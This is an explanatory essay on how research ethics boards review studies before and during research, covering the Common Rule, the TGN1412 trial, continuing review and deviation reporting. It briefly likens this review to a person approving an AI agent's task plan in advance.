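# Research ethics review before and during a study, and what it shows about approving AI agent tasks in advance

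## What does a research ethics board do before a study begins, and why must it act first?

A research ethics board is a committee that judges whether a study on people may go ahead. US regulations call it an institutional review board, or IRB; many other countries call it a research ethics committee. Researchers give the board a protocol, the written plan of the study, and for most studies that carry any real risk, they may not involve any participants until the board has approved it. This advance examination is called prior review. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues, 2016) cites a federal official's 2014 estimate of around 6,000 boards in the United States.

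Ethics review before a study depends on a committee's ability to judge work that nobody has done yet. Research institutions have some fifty years of experience with whether work approved in advance stays acceptable once it is under way, and people who use AI agents now face a similar question.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025), an essay on using language models in ethics review, describes such a system as one that receives a goal, breaks it into steps and executes them "with no further human input". In some set-ups, the agent first displays a task plan, meaning the steps it proposes or has instructions to take, and a person approves or refuses the plan before the steps run. That person is in roughly the same position as a board member reviewing a study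 protocol, because each must judge mainly from a description of future conduct.

### Members and applications

The main US regulations are called the Common Rule because a number of federal departments adopted the same text. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), requires a board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no personal or immediate family tie to the institution. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) distinguishes scientists from nonscientists by how their training, background and occupation would incline them to view scientific work. The rule does not prohibit one person from being both the nonscientist and the outsider, so a small board could consist of four scientists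 from the university and a local lawyer. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

A full board acts at a convened meeting. A majority of its members must be present, including a nonscientist, and approval requires a majority of those present. A board of the minimum size can therefore approve a study with three members present and two in favour.

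Researchers usually submit an application form, the protocol, the consent document and whatever else participants will see, such as advertisements and questionnaires. For a drug trial, they also send what the sponsor knows about the drug's safety. The consent document must open with a short summary of the information most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. It then covers the purpose of the study, how long participation lasts, the procedures, the foreseeable risks, any benefits, the alternatives, confidentiality, and the right to leave at any time without penalty. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report from their own experience that submissions often lack key details or whole documents, are inconsistent, or use heavy jargon in text meant for participants, so boards spend part of their effort working out what the researchers plan to do.

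### Routes and decisions

How closely a board reviews an application depends mostly on the study's risk. The benchmark is minimal risk, which means that any harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

The lightest route is exemption, which the Common Rule allows for eight categories of research. These include ordinary classroom research, surveys whose answers nobody can trace to a person, taste tests, and brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree to them, such as having them solve puzzles under different noise conditions. Most of the rule doesn't apply to exempt studies, but for some of them a board must still do a limited review, mainly of how the researchers will protect privacy.

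Expedited review is for studies that appear on a list published by HHS and carry no more than minimal risk, and for minor changes to research that a board has already approved. The chair can do the review alone or assign it to one or more experienced members. The procedure leans towards approval in two ways. An expedited reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject one. A reviewer who thinks a listed study carries more than minimal risk must also document why, but a reviewer who accepts the lower rating doesn't have to.

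Everything else goes to the full board, though the sorting isn't always consistent. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe protocols that went to a full board while very similar ones were classed as exempt or expedited.

A board can approve a study, require changes first, or disapprove it. It must notify the researchers of its decision in writing, and if it disapproves, it must give its reasons and let them respond. The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has disapproved.

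### The approval criteria

The board can approve a study only if it finds that every applicable item on a fixed list is satisfied. Some items concern the submitted document, and the board can check them during its review by reading carefully. Others require it to predict what the researchers will do or what harm will follow. The regulation does not sort the items this way, but the distinction affects how much an approval can guarantee.

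| What the board must find | What the finding rests on |
|---|---|
| The design is sound, exposes nobody to needless risk and, where appropriate, relies on procedures that participants would undergo anyway | Mostly the plan; the risk that remains is a **prediction about harm** |
| The risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge | **Prediction about harm** and benefit, followed by a value judgement |
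| The selection of participants is fair, given the purpose and setting of the study | The plan; who in fact enrols is a **prediction about conduct** |
| Researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or a legal representative | **Prediction about conduct** |
| Researchers will document consent properly, unless the board waives this | **Prediction about conduct** |
| Where appropriate, the plan provides adequately for monitoring the data to keep participants safe | The plan, though "adequate" depends on which harms turn up |
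| Where appropriate, there are adequate protections for privacy and confidentiality | The plan, with the same caveat |
| Where participants are open to coercion or undue influence, the study includes extra safeguards | The plan |

The two consent items are the clearest predictions. A board can read the consent form line by line, but it cannot know how a tired research nurse will present it to a frightened patient months into recruitment. Comparing risks with benefits requires a different kind of prediction, which the rule deliberately limits. Boards should consider only what may result from the research itself, not the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy.

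Departments that adopted the policy print their own copies, which can come to differ. The Justice Department's copy, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* as of July 2026, has the same criteria but an older description of vulnerable people that includes pregnant women. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has a parallel list for the studies it oversees. That list, as copied in FindLaw's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, has an additional requirement for research on children.

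Boards give some criteria more attention than others. Bloss and colleagues cite a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 board panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels consistently discussed the consent document and asked for changes to it in 88% of cases. Among studies above minimal risk, 21% of the reviews did not address ways to minimise risk, and half did not compare risks with benefits. Members may have considered these questions privately before the meeting, so the omissions do not prove neglect. Still, the panels talked most about a document they could edit on the spot, and less about the estimates of harm on which much of the case for approval depends.

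### How prior review became law

The earliest modern code on research ethics, the Nuremberg Code, left the judgement to researchers and did not provide for a committee. American judges in Nuremberg set it out in 1947, at the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The first of its ten principles for permissible experiments requires voluntary consent and makes each person who starts, directs or takes part in the experiment responsible for checking the quality of that consent.

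When the US National Institutes of Health opened its research hospital, the Clinical Center, in 1953, it required a group of colleagues to consider in advance any procedure that departed from accepted medical practice or involved unusual hazard. That policy covered only the institutes' own research. In 1966 the US Public Health Service extended advance review to outside institutions that received its grants. A committee of the investigator's institutional associates had to review the participants' rights and welfare, the method of obtaining consent, and the risks and benefits. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki (1964) began as guidance to doctors, and its 1975 revision added a provision for an independent committee to comment on each protocol.

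These were conditions of employment or funding, or professional norms. Congress made prior review a statutory requirement with the National Research Act of 1974, after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study, in which federal researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. The Act required review boards at institutions that applied for Public Health Service research grants and set up a national commission. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 grounded the system in respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and securing benefit) and justice. HHS and the FDA rewrote their regulations in 1981 on the basis of that report. The shared federal text followed on 18 June 1991, according to the source note to the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2012). A major revision took general effect in January 2019.

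Over those decades, the judgement moved from the researcher's conscience to a panel of colleagues, and then to a committee with at least one outsider. The law makes that committee's approval a condition of federal money. From 1953 on, every version of the review required a decision before the experiment began.

### Why the board acts first

The simplest reason for the board to act first is that a researcher must obtain consent before involving anyone, unless the rule allows a waiver. The explanation that participants read therefore has to be right from the first day. If a later audit finds that the form was misleading, the people who signed it will already have taken part, and correcting the form cannot undo that.

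Some harm is also permanent. Nobody can take back a dose after a participant reacts to it, or make an employer forget a leaked diagnosis. An inquiry afterwards can lead to compensation and protect the next participant, but it comes too late to prevent the injury. The more severe and permanent the possible harm, the stronger the case for checking in advance.

Researchers know their own studies best, but they are poorly placed to be the only judges of them because they have spent months on the design and their careers depend on finishing and publishing. Bloss and colleagues, who sharply criticize the boards, acknowledge that a researcher's mandate to conduct and publish studies can conflict with the mandate to protect participants. Even an honest researcher can underrate a risk when taking it seriously could keep the team from getting its results.

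Refusing a study also does the least harm before enrolment, when the researchers lose their preparation and some time. Months into a trial, a refusal may interrupt treatment that patients have come to rely on and waste the contribution of everyone who has already taken part. A committee that can see that harm will probably find it harder to refuse. Under the Common Rule, federally supported research that needs board approval may "under no condition" begin until the institution has certified that approval, so the decision comes before those harms can arise.

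Prior review has drawbacks too. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe understaffed offices and slow reviews that delay useful research without necessarily protecting anyone better. At a 2015 workshop in San Diego held by Bloss and colleagues, 11 researchers and board professionals considered eliminating approval altogether. In one proposal, researchers would post their plans and risks publicly for certified peers to examine. In another, modelled on aviation safety reporting, researchers would escape punishment if they promptly reported a harm, but not if they concealed it. The participants came up with these ideas in a half-day brainstorming session and did not test them. Under the reporting scheme, people would also learn from a harm only after it had occurred, which is tolerable for an upsetting survey question but much less so for an experimental drug.

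Most of the disagreement is about when prior review stops being worth the burden. Three of the four reasons for it are weaker when the possible harm is small and easy to repair, and the exempt categories already reflect that. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* reports that the department is considering going further, with wider exemptions for some low-risk research and more flexibility in how boards review trivial changes to a protocol. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, reported on 20 September 2026 that the department was still working on the proposed rule and had not yet published it.

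## What can a board know on the day it approves a study?

An application can leave a board without three kinds of information. The first is how people will react to a drug that no one has taken. The second is existing evidence that the researchers did not find or did not pass on. The third is what the research team will do, which may differ from what it planned in the protocol. A board with more time and expertise could recover much of the missing evidence. It could not learn the other two before the study began, but it could still ask how the plan would limit the damage if a prediction turned out to be wrong.

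### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, in London, researchers gave people an antibody called TGN1412 for the first time. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. The antibody binds to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. T cells normally also need a signal through a separate receptor to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them without it. TeGenero expected the drug to increase mainly the number of regulatory T cells, which hold immune attacks in check.

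The case for its safety rested largely on tests in monkeys. Attarwala (2010) recounts in *TGN1412* that the company chose two macaque species because it believed the relevant part of their CD28 matched the human version exactly. The monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, given weekly for four weeks, without any sign of illness, though some of their cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation, rose moderately. The first human dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

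Dividing the highest harmless animal dose by a large safety factor makes sense if the drug affects animals and people in the same way, only more or less strongly. If the animals lack the mechanism that causes the harm, their harmless dose is a poor guide to what is safe for people, even after it is divided by 500. That seems to have happened with TGN1412. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* reports that macaque T cells lose CD28 as they develop into effector memory cells, the type that responded to TGN1412 in laboratory tests, whereas human T cells keep it. Scientists did not know about this difference in 2006, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*.

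Eight healthy men took part in the trial, at a unit that the contract research company Parexel ran on the premises of Northwick Park Hospital. Six received the drug and two received saline. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), the report by the doctors who later treated the men, describes infusions of three to six minutes that began at 8 a.m., ten minutes apart. The last of the six received the drug at 9 a.m. Five of the six developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. Even if the first man reacted fastest, his headache began at about the time the fifth was receiving the drug. Under the protocol, an outside laboratory analysed blood samples eight hours after the infusions, too late to warn anyone.

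All six men developed fever, low blood pressure and a racing heart. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung injury, kidney failure and a disorder of blood clotting. The cause was a cytokine storm, an uncontrolled release of inflammatory proteins. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

### What the reviewers asked

Two bodies had approved the trial: the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs in the UK, and the Brent Medical Ethics Committee, which did the job of a US review board. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reconstructs what each of them asked. The ethics committee discussed the application on 23 January 2006 and then wrote to the researchers for more information. It wanted:

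- the name of whomever they would consult if they detected abnormal T cells
- an explanation of how they had calculated the seemingly high payment to volunteers
- to know whether they would screen for tuberculosis and HIV
- a report on the drug's toxicology from a clinical immunologist, with a short CV
- a simpler information sheet.

These are sensible questions, but the committee did not ask about the plan to dose eight men within about two hours, or what the "appropriate measures" for handling a cytokine reaction would be. The MHRA's medical assessor did not ask about those points either, or about the choice of healthy volunteers over patients or the wait for immunological results. The assessor called the ratio of benefit to risk "favourable", although the volunteers stood to gain nothing medically.

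The application mentioned the danger. The committee received responses from three immunologists, but only one response directly addressed the trial's design, and it came on TeGenero's own letterhead. Its author rated the risk of a cytokine reaction as "low, although it cannot be completely excluded", and promised close monitoring. So the reviewers knew which reaction to worry about and had an estimate of its likelihood from the company with the most to gain from approval, but they could not know that the estimate was badly wrong.

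The bioethicists Jonathan Kimmelman and Alex London had proposed that reviewers examine the quality of animal studies more critically and look at evidence on related drugs. Lavery (2011), in *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?*, considered whether this would have helped in the TGN1412 trial. He thought it would have in principle, because reviewers would have had to ask whether the monkeys were similar enough to people. But he doubted that anything would have prompted the decisive question, because the animal results did not reveal what the animals lacked. He called this a "black swan" problem, one that stays hidden until scrutiny or experience exposes it.

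Lavery is probably right about the biological mechanism, but a committee didn't need to know it to distrust the estimate. In November 2005 the Academy of Medical Sciences had warned that most monoclonal antibodies, the class of drug that includes TGN1412, are so specific to human targets that they have little effect in the animals used for safety tests. Attarwala notes that a small number of patients had suffered similar reactions to three other antibodies. A textbook of pharmaceutical medicine already advised leaving enough time between volunteers. These facts gave reviewers good reason to want one man dosed first, followed by a wait. With a wait of several hours, the reaction would most likely have put one man in intensive care instead of six. That would still have been terrible for him, and no committee could have ruled it out from the documents it had.

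### What changed afterwards

The MHRA's investigation found that Parexel had given the drug as the approved protocol specified and that TeGenero's product had no manufacturing fault. Mayor (2006), in *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, reported that the regulator attributed the illness to effects in humans that the animal studies had not predicted. The participants became ill even though the staff followed the approved plan, so compliance alone does not show that a study is safe.

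The health secretary then appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. Its final report, published in December 2006, made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the group wanted researchers in trials of this type to give the first dose to one person and wait for any reaction before dosing anyone else. It also thought patients might be better first recipients than healthy volunteers when a drug acts on the immune system. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) lists the group's other main concerns as the sharing of safety information, conservative dosing and the regulator's access to independent expertise.

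Investigators also reproduced the reaction in the laboratory, which Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* treats as the crucial part of the final report. TGN1412 provoked human blood cells only under particular conditions, such as when researchers fixed it to a plastic surface. Judged by those tests, the volunteers had received close to the dose that stimulates immune cells the most. The danger was somewhere between unknowable and overlooked, because a test on human cells could have revealed it before the trial, but TeGenero's own tests had not, and nobody then knew which version to run.

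The MHRA had already changed its procedure on 1 May 2006. Before authorising any first trial of a monoclonal antibody, or of another new type of drug aimed at the immune system, it would seek an additional expert opinion. It found six trials that it had approved or was considering but that had not started, and all six sponsors agreed to suspend their plans until the experts had advised. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on reducing risk in first trials in people. According to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, the agency revised the guideline after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France, in 2016.

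The Royal Statistical Society went further on what a protocol should contain. It wanted researchers to justify the interval between volunteers, give the delay before safety results arrive, estimate how many adverse reactions to expect at each dose, and appraise their own uncertainty about these figures. If anyone had foreseen even a remote possibility of a cytokine storm, it wanted the trial held only in a hospital with full intensive facilities. A committee can check all of this on paper. These requirements make researchers write down how little they know and plan the trial accordingly, but they don't predict the reaction.

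The society was less happy with another change from around the time of the trial, when ethics committees in the National Health Service were advised that they could generally rely on the MHRA to assess the safety of drug trials instead of doing so themselves. Committees had to include members with statistical expertise, but the MHRA could authorise a trial without such expertise. Dividing the work this way can improve review if the specialist body is better equipped, but it can also lead each reviewer to assume that the other has checked the dosing schedule.

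### Evidence that the board could have had

Some dangers are already documented when a board meets. Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, died in 2001 after inhaling a chemical that earlier publications had described as a risk to the lungs. A board can insist on a more thorough search of the literature, which can find such evidence, and can ask for an opinion from someone the sponsor does not employ.

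None of this helps unless boards ask, and the study of panel meetings by Lidz and colleagues suggests that they often don't. The panels tended to discuss consent forms more than risk and, according to Bloss and colleagues, rarely discussed plans for monitoring data or protecting vulnerable participants. In 60% of cases where a protocol excluded a group of people without explaining why, the panel did not discuss the exclusion. Training, a checklist or a firmer chairperson might correct these failures, because the panels could have found the relevant information in the application or by asking one question.

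The same panels often asked researchers to change the design of their studies. Bloss and colleagues see this as a sign of trouble because they consider design outside a board's mission. That view is hard to reconcile with the Common Rule, which requires sound design as a condition of approval, and even harder to accept after TGN1412, where the ten-minute interval was a design decision. The more reasonable worry is that a panel without a statistician or a relevant specialist may demand changes that make a study worse.

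Boards also reach different conclusions from the same documents. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) gathered 198 empirical studies of research ethics review, 61 of which examined variation between boards. Several studies that compared boards with existing standards reported that boards interpreted and applied the same guidelines differently, and others found that boards within one jurisdiction wanted different things in an application. Most of the 198 studies were surveys or analyses of administrative records, so they are better at showing that boards differ than at explaining why.

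In one of the more careful comparisons in that collection, Angell and colleagues (2006) took 18 applications that three British committees had each reviewed independently, and found that the committees disagreed about seven. The sample is small and the researchers chose it deliberately, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Still, the committees worked under the same rules in the same region.

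How worrying this is depends on what the committees disagreed about. If one committee missed a hazard that another noticed, better review would bring their decisions closer together. If both saw the hazard but weighed it differently against the value of the research, they disagreed on a judgement that the rules leave to them, and more information would not settle it. We can't tell these cases apart by counting split decisions. In both cases, the protection participants get depends partly on which committee reviewed the study.

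### Questions that arise during the research

Of everything in an application, a board is least able to verify the promises about conduct. It can ask about the team's training, staffing and past record, all of which make good conduct more likely. But even the most conscientious researcher will meet situations that the protocol doesn't cover.

The Australian scholars Marilys Guillemin and Lynn Gillam introduced the usual terms for this problem in *Ethics, Reflexivity, and "Ethically Important Moments" in Research* (2004). Procedural ethics is the process of getting a committee's approval, including the forms, consent documents and assurances. Ethics in practice covers the everyday moral questions that arise during the research. They paid particular attention to "ethically important moments", when a researcher must respond at once and the response can help or harm someone.

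Their example comes from interview research on women with heart disease. The study has approval, and the participant has consented to talk about her illness. During the interview, she discloses that her husband had sexually abused their daughter. While the woman waits for a reply, the interviewer has to decide whether to stop the recorder, whether to return to the heart condition or let her go on, what comfort to offer, and whether she is obliged to act on anything she has heard. The committee had reviewed questions about heart disease, and no one reading them would have expected this answer.

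A good committee could have helped somewhat. It might have required a list of support services, a clear explanation in the consent form of the limits of confidentiality, and some training in how to respond to distress. Many studies now have such arrangements, but even with them the interviewer wouldn't know whether this woman wants advice or only wants someone to know. Guillemin and Gillam still see a use for committee review, which they think makes researchers consider basic protections before they start. For what happens afterwards they recommend reflexivity, the habit of examining one's own part in the research as it proceeds. This depends on the researcher, and a committee can encourage it but not inspect it.

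The heart disease interview also differs from a broken promise, such as skipping the consent form, which someone could in theory detect by comparing the interviewer's conduct with the protocol. An interviewer who handles a disclosure clumsily may have followed every line of the protocol.

### The case against prior review

Some critics conclude that if a board can't foresee reactions, often overlooks evidence and can't verify conduct, society should stop requiring its permission. Carl Schneider, an American law professor, made the fullest version of this argument in *The Censor's Hand* (2015). Most research, he argues, carries little risk, and ordinary law and professional discipline already deter much of the serious misconduct. Review, on the other hand, definitely takes up researchers' and staff time with paperwork, shrinks or prevents some studies, and delays useful findings. When a finding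 is about a treatment, the delay harms patients who would have benefited in the meantime, though nobody counts them as harmed by the board. Schneider also objects that boards apply vague principles with little accountability.

Murray Dyck and Gary Allen reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Is Mandatory Research Ethics Reviewing Ethical?* (2013). They held review boards to the standards that boards apply to research, and judged that review is not respectful, just or beneficial enough to justify its costs. They would hand responsibility to researchers, except perhaps where participants are so vulnerable that someone else needs to protect their interests.

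The critics are right that there is little evidence that ethics review works. Nicholls and colleagues found no controlled trial of it, randomised or otherwise, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether boards protect participants.

Defenders of prior review reasonably reply that its benefits are hard to observe. If a board refuses a dangerous study, or the designers improve it before submission because they expect questions, there are no injured participants to count. The lack of proof that review works is therefore weak evidence that it does nothing. Defenders can also point to the British authorities' response to TGN1412, a disastrous trial that two reviewers had approved. The authorities added a more expert review in advance, because the faults that were easiest to correct were in the written plan.

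This reply also has a weakness, because an appeal to unobserved deterrence could justify almost any amount of bureaucracy, and it doesn't show that a form for a low-risk survey prevents anything. The few available findings can support either side. Nicholls and colleagues cite a study by de Jong and others, in which projects that exchanged more correspondence with an ethics committee were less likely to reach publication. The committees may have worn the researchers down, or weak projects may have attracted more questions and would have failed anyway.

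Following approved studies over the long term would help to separate these explanations, but only two of the 198 studies used longitudinal data. McKenzie and colleagues attempted such a follow-up and had difficulty getting ethical approval, on the grounds that they were not asking the triallists for consent to look at their ethics applications.

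## What does a board require after approval?

Once a board approves a study, the researchers may start work. Until the study ends, they must renew the approval by a set date, ask before they change the protocol, and report certain mistakes and harms. The board thereby learns some of what it couldn't know when it approved the study. Most of this information comes from the researchers, so the board depends on what they notice and report.

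After approval, a federally funded drug trial must satisfy both the Common Rule and the FDA's regulations. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that oversees the Common Rule, also issues guidance, which is advice except where it cites a regulation. Its main documents on this stage are *Reviewing and Reporting Unanticipated Problems Involving Risks to Subjects or Others* (2007) and the guidance on continuing review that HHS published in 2010. Both predate the revised Common Rule, but HHS still presents them as OHRP's general thinking.

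Many of the regulations require an institution to have a written procedure but leave the details to the institution. For example, an institution must have a procedure for prompt reporting of problems, but the regulations don't define "prompt", so the deadlines come from guidance and local policy. The FDA recently updated its advice on these procedures, according to *FDA Updates Guidance For Written IRB Policies* (2026), a Clinical Leader article supplied by a review-board company.

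### Continuing review

Continuing review is the board's periodic re-examination of an ongoing study. FDA regulations require it at intervals that suit the degree of risk, and at least once a year (eCFR, *IRB Functions and Operations*, as of 11 June 2026). The Common Rule sets the same limit for studies that need the full board (FindLaw), but its 2018 revision ended yearly review for many others. Researchers on those other studies must still get amendments approved and report problems (University of Pittsburgh). The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) reported that the FDA intended to bring its rules into line with the revised Common Rule, but the FDA's yearly minimum was still in force in June 2026.

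A board can set a shorter interval. HHS advises boards to consider how serious and uncertain the risks are, how vulnerable the participants are, whether the treatment is new, how fast people will enrol, and the researchers' experience and record. A board can also tie the review to enrolment, for instance by requiring it after six months or after the fifth participant, whichever comes first. That condition would not have helped in the TGN1412 trial, where six men received the drug within an hour, because only the protocol can slow down a trial that moves that fast.

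For the review itself, HHS recommends that researchers send a short summary of the project and a progress report covering:

- how many people have enrolled, at this institution and across the whole study
- amendments since the last review
- new information, published or not, especially about risks
- unanticipated problems and adverse events
- how many people withdrew, and why
- complaints.

Researchers also send the current protocol and consent form, any changes they propose, and the latest report from a data monitoring committee if the study has one. In many studies, they report harms in a single sentence, saying that there were no unanticipated problems and that adverse events were about as frequent and severe as expected.

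The board must then find again that the study meets every criterion for approval, including sound design and fair selection. HHS tells boards to presume that the study still meets the criteria and to look for new information that would change their minds. Slow enrolment, for example, may mean that the study will never answer its question, and withdrawals after serious adverse events may mean that the risks are greater than the board thought. The board also checks that researchers are using the current consent form and that its description of the risks is up to date. If the progress report doesn't match the protocol, HHS advises the board to ask for an explanation and either postpone renewal or renew for a short period, such as a month.

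The presumption saves a great deal of work, and most studies probably deserve it. But a poor first decision may go unexamined unless someone sends the board a reason to reopen it. HHS doesn't expect the board to search the scientific literature, so that reason will usually have to come from the researchers or whoever monitors the study.

A board can also check for itself. It must identify in its written procedures which studies need someone other than the researchers to confirm that nothing important has changed. HHS suggests choosing some at random, along with complex or unusually risky studies and those run by people who have broken the rules before. The board may also observe the research or the consent conversation, or send someone else to do so.

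Researchers sometimes ask to skip the yearly review because the board has just approved an amendment. In *Continuing review comes once a year at least*, the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences refuses these requests because the renewal form collects information that the amendment form leaves out. When a board approves an amendment, it has reviewed one change, and the renewal date stays the same.

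### When approval runs out

An approval lapses if the board has not renewed it by its expiry date, whether the researchers sent the form late or the board failed to act in time. The Common Rule allows no grace period. All research activity involving participants must then stop, including analysis of private information that identifies them, and nobody new may enrol. Boards often send reminders, but HHS regards these as a courtesy.

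The exception is for people already in the study, who may continue if that is in their best interests. For example, a patient may be benefiting from a trial drug, or may be in danger if it stops abruptly. The researcher can make the first judgement, perhaps with the patient's doctor, and should ask the board to confirm it as soon as possible. The chair or another designated member can confirm it for all the participants together or for each one separately. Because the exception is for the participants' benefit, a visit that only collects study data would normally have to wait.

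HHS does not treat a lapse in approval as a suspension, which is a board's decision to halt a study, so the institution doesn't have to report a single lapse to OHRP. It may have to report repeated lapses as non-compliance. A board can avoid a lapse by renewing approval with conditions before the deadline, even if the researchers need more time to meet them.

Expiry differs from the other duties because it takes effect even if researchers send the board nothing. Researchers who don't send the renewal form lose permission to continue, and the board can see this from its own calendar. If they fail to report a mistake, they can carry on, at least until someone finds out.

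### Changes to the protocol

The Common Rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, and the FDA's regulations both require researchers to follow the approved protocol until the board has approved an amendment. The full board reviews any change that is more than minor. If a trial runs at several hospitals, OHRP also advises the local researcher to consult the sponsor or coordinating centre first, because a change at one site can affect the whole study.

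The duty applies even when the change would make participants safer. In a letter about trials overseen by the US National Cancer Institute's Cancer Therapy Evaluation Program, HHS explained that researchers who learn of a new risk must have the board approve the revised consent form before they use it. They may not enrol anyone new in the meantime, so the wait delays the study but doesn't expose new participants to an undisclosed risk. Researchers may also need to tell people who enrolled earlier, which OHRP lists among the possible corrective actions.

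Researchers may make a change first and seek approval afterwards only when this is necessary to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The hazard only has to be apparent, so a researcher can act on a reasonable suspicion before there is proof. But it must also be immediate, and the change must be necessary. A doctor can stop a drug at once if it seems to be poisoning people, but cannot use the exception for a more convenient clinic schedule or a safety improvement that can wait for the board's next meeting.

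A researcher who makes an urgent safety change without waiting for approval still has to tell the board. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* sets a deadline of 5 business days for studies of medical devices and 14 for all others. The 5-day limit matches the FDA's regulation for device studies, while the 14-day limit is the university's own. Researchers there must file the change twice, once as an unanticipated problem, with an explanation of why it couldn't wait, and once as an amendment.

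### Deviations and non-compliance

Many departures from a protocol are mistakes discovered later. The FDA's regulations do not define a protocol deviation, so its draft guidance, *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), proposes a definition from an international guideline, which covers "any change, divergence, or departure" from the study design or procedures in the protocol. The draft also covers rare planned exceptions for one person, such as enrolling a volunteer slightly over the age limit. These need the board's approval in advance unless there is an immediate hazard.

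The FDA wants researchers and sponsors to single out "important" deviations, those that might significantly affect participants' rights, safety or well-being, or the reliability of the data. Its examples include:

- giving someone the wrong dose
- failing to obtain consent
- missing a laboratory test that monitors safety
- keeping someone on a drug after they meet the criteria for stopping it.

A visit slightly outside its scheduled window is normally a lesser deviation. A missing staff signature on a list of who does which job is usually not a deviation, because protocols rarely go into that much detail.

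In a drug trial, the researcher should report every known deviation to the sponsor and highlight the important ones. The FDA also recommends that researchers send important deviations to the board when they identify them, according to *FDA warns of important clinical trial protocol deviations*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. WCG, a company that runs review boards, points out in *Protocol Deviations Explained* that researchers don't have to tell the board about the lesser ones.

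The guidance was still a draft in March 2026, when Shah (2026) described it to clinical research staff in *Protocol Deviations*. The draft fits with ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good practice in drug trials, which regulators and industry adopted in January 2025. Under that guideline, sponsors set criteria for each trial to determine which deviations are important.

This sorting spares boards from reviewing minor errors such as missing initials, but the person who made the mistake is often the first to decide how much it matters. The sponsor's review is a partial check. Hogan Lovells notes that the FDA wants sponsors to examine the types and numbers of lesser deviations and reclassify them if necessary. For example, thirty late blood tests at the same clinic suggest that the safety monitoring isn't working, even if a single late test may mean nothing.

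Binding rules require institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting serious or continuing non-compliance to the board, to their own officials and to the government. The Common Rule requires reports to the department or agency head and to OHRP or its equivalent, and FDA rules require reports to the FDA.

### Unanticipated problems

An unanticipated problem calls into question the estimate of risk on which the board based its approval. The regulations use the term without defining it, so OHRP set out a test with three parts, all of which an event must meet:

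1. It is unexpected in nature, severity or frequency, given the study documents and the kind of people taking part.
2. It is related or possibly related to the research, meaning there is a reasonable possibility that the research procedures caused it.
3. It suggests that the research puts people at greater risk of harm than anyone had recognised. The harm may be physical, psychological, economic or social.

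Most adverse events do not meet the first part of the test. An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence during a study, whether or not the study caused it, and sick people have many of them. OHRP describes a patient in a trial for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who dies of an infection after chemotherapy weakens his immune system. Even though the researchers conclude that the treatment caused his death, it does not meet the test if the protocol and consent form described this risk and such deaths are no more frequent than expected.

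Other events fail the second part. In another of OHRP's examples, a patient with advanced kidney cancer joins a study of hypnosis for pain and dies of a blood clot in the lungs during the first session. The researcher attributes the clot to the cancer, so the death is not an unanticipated problem, even though it happened during the study.

An event can count as a reportable unanticipated problem even if it hurts nobody. OHRP's examples include a pharmacy error that gives a participant ten times the planned dose without any detectable harm, and the theft of an unencrypted laptop holding students' answers about illegal drug use. In both cases the study exposed people to more risk than the board had accepted.

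Frequency is harder to judge because each case may look ordinary. OHRP describes a hypothetical trial of a stent, a tube that holds an artery open, in which researchers expect up to 5% of patients to need emergency bypass surgery. Of the first 20 patients, 10 need it. The consent form warned of the operation, so a doctor who saw only one case would have no reason to report it. Someone has to count the cases across the trial, so OHRP wants a sponsor, statistical centre or data monitoring committee to do this in studies that need it. It considers the board generally the wrong body to monitor research.

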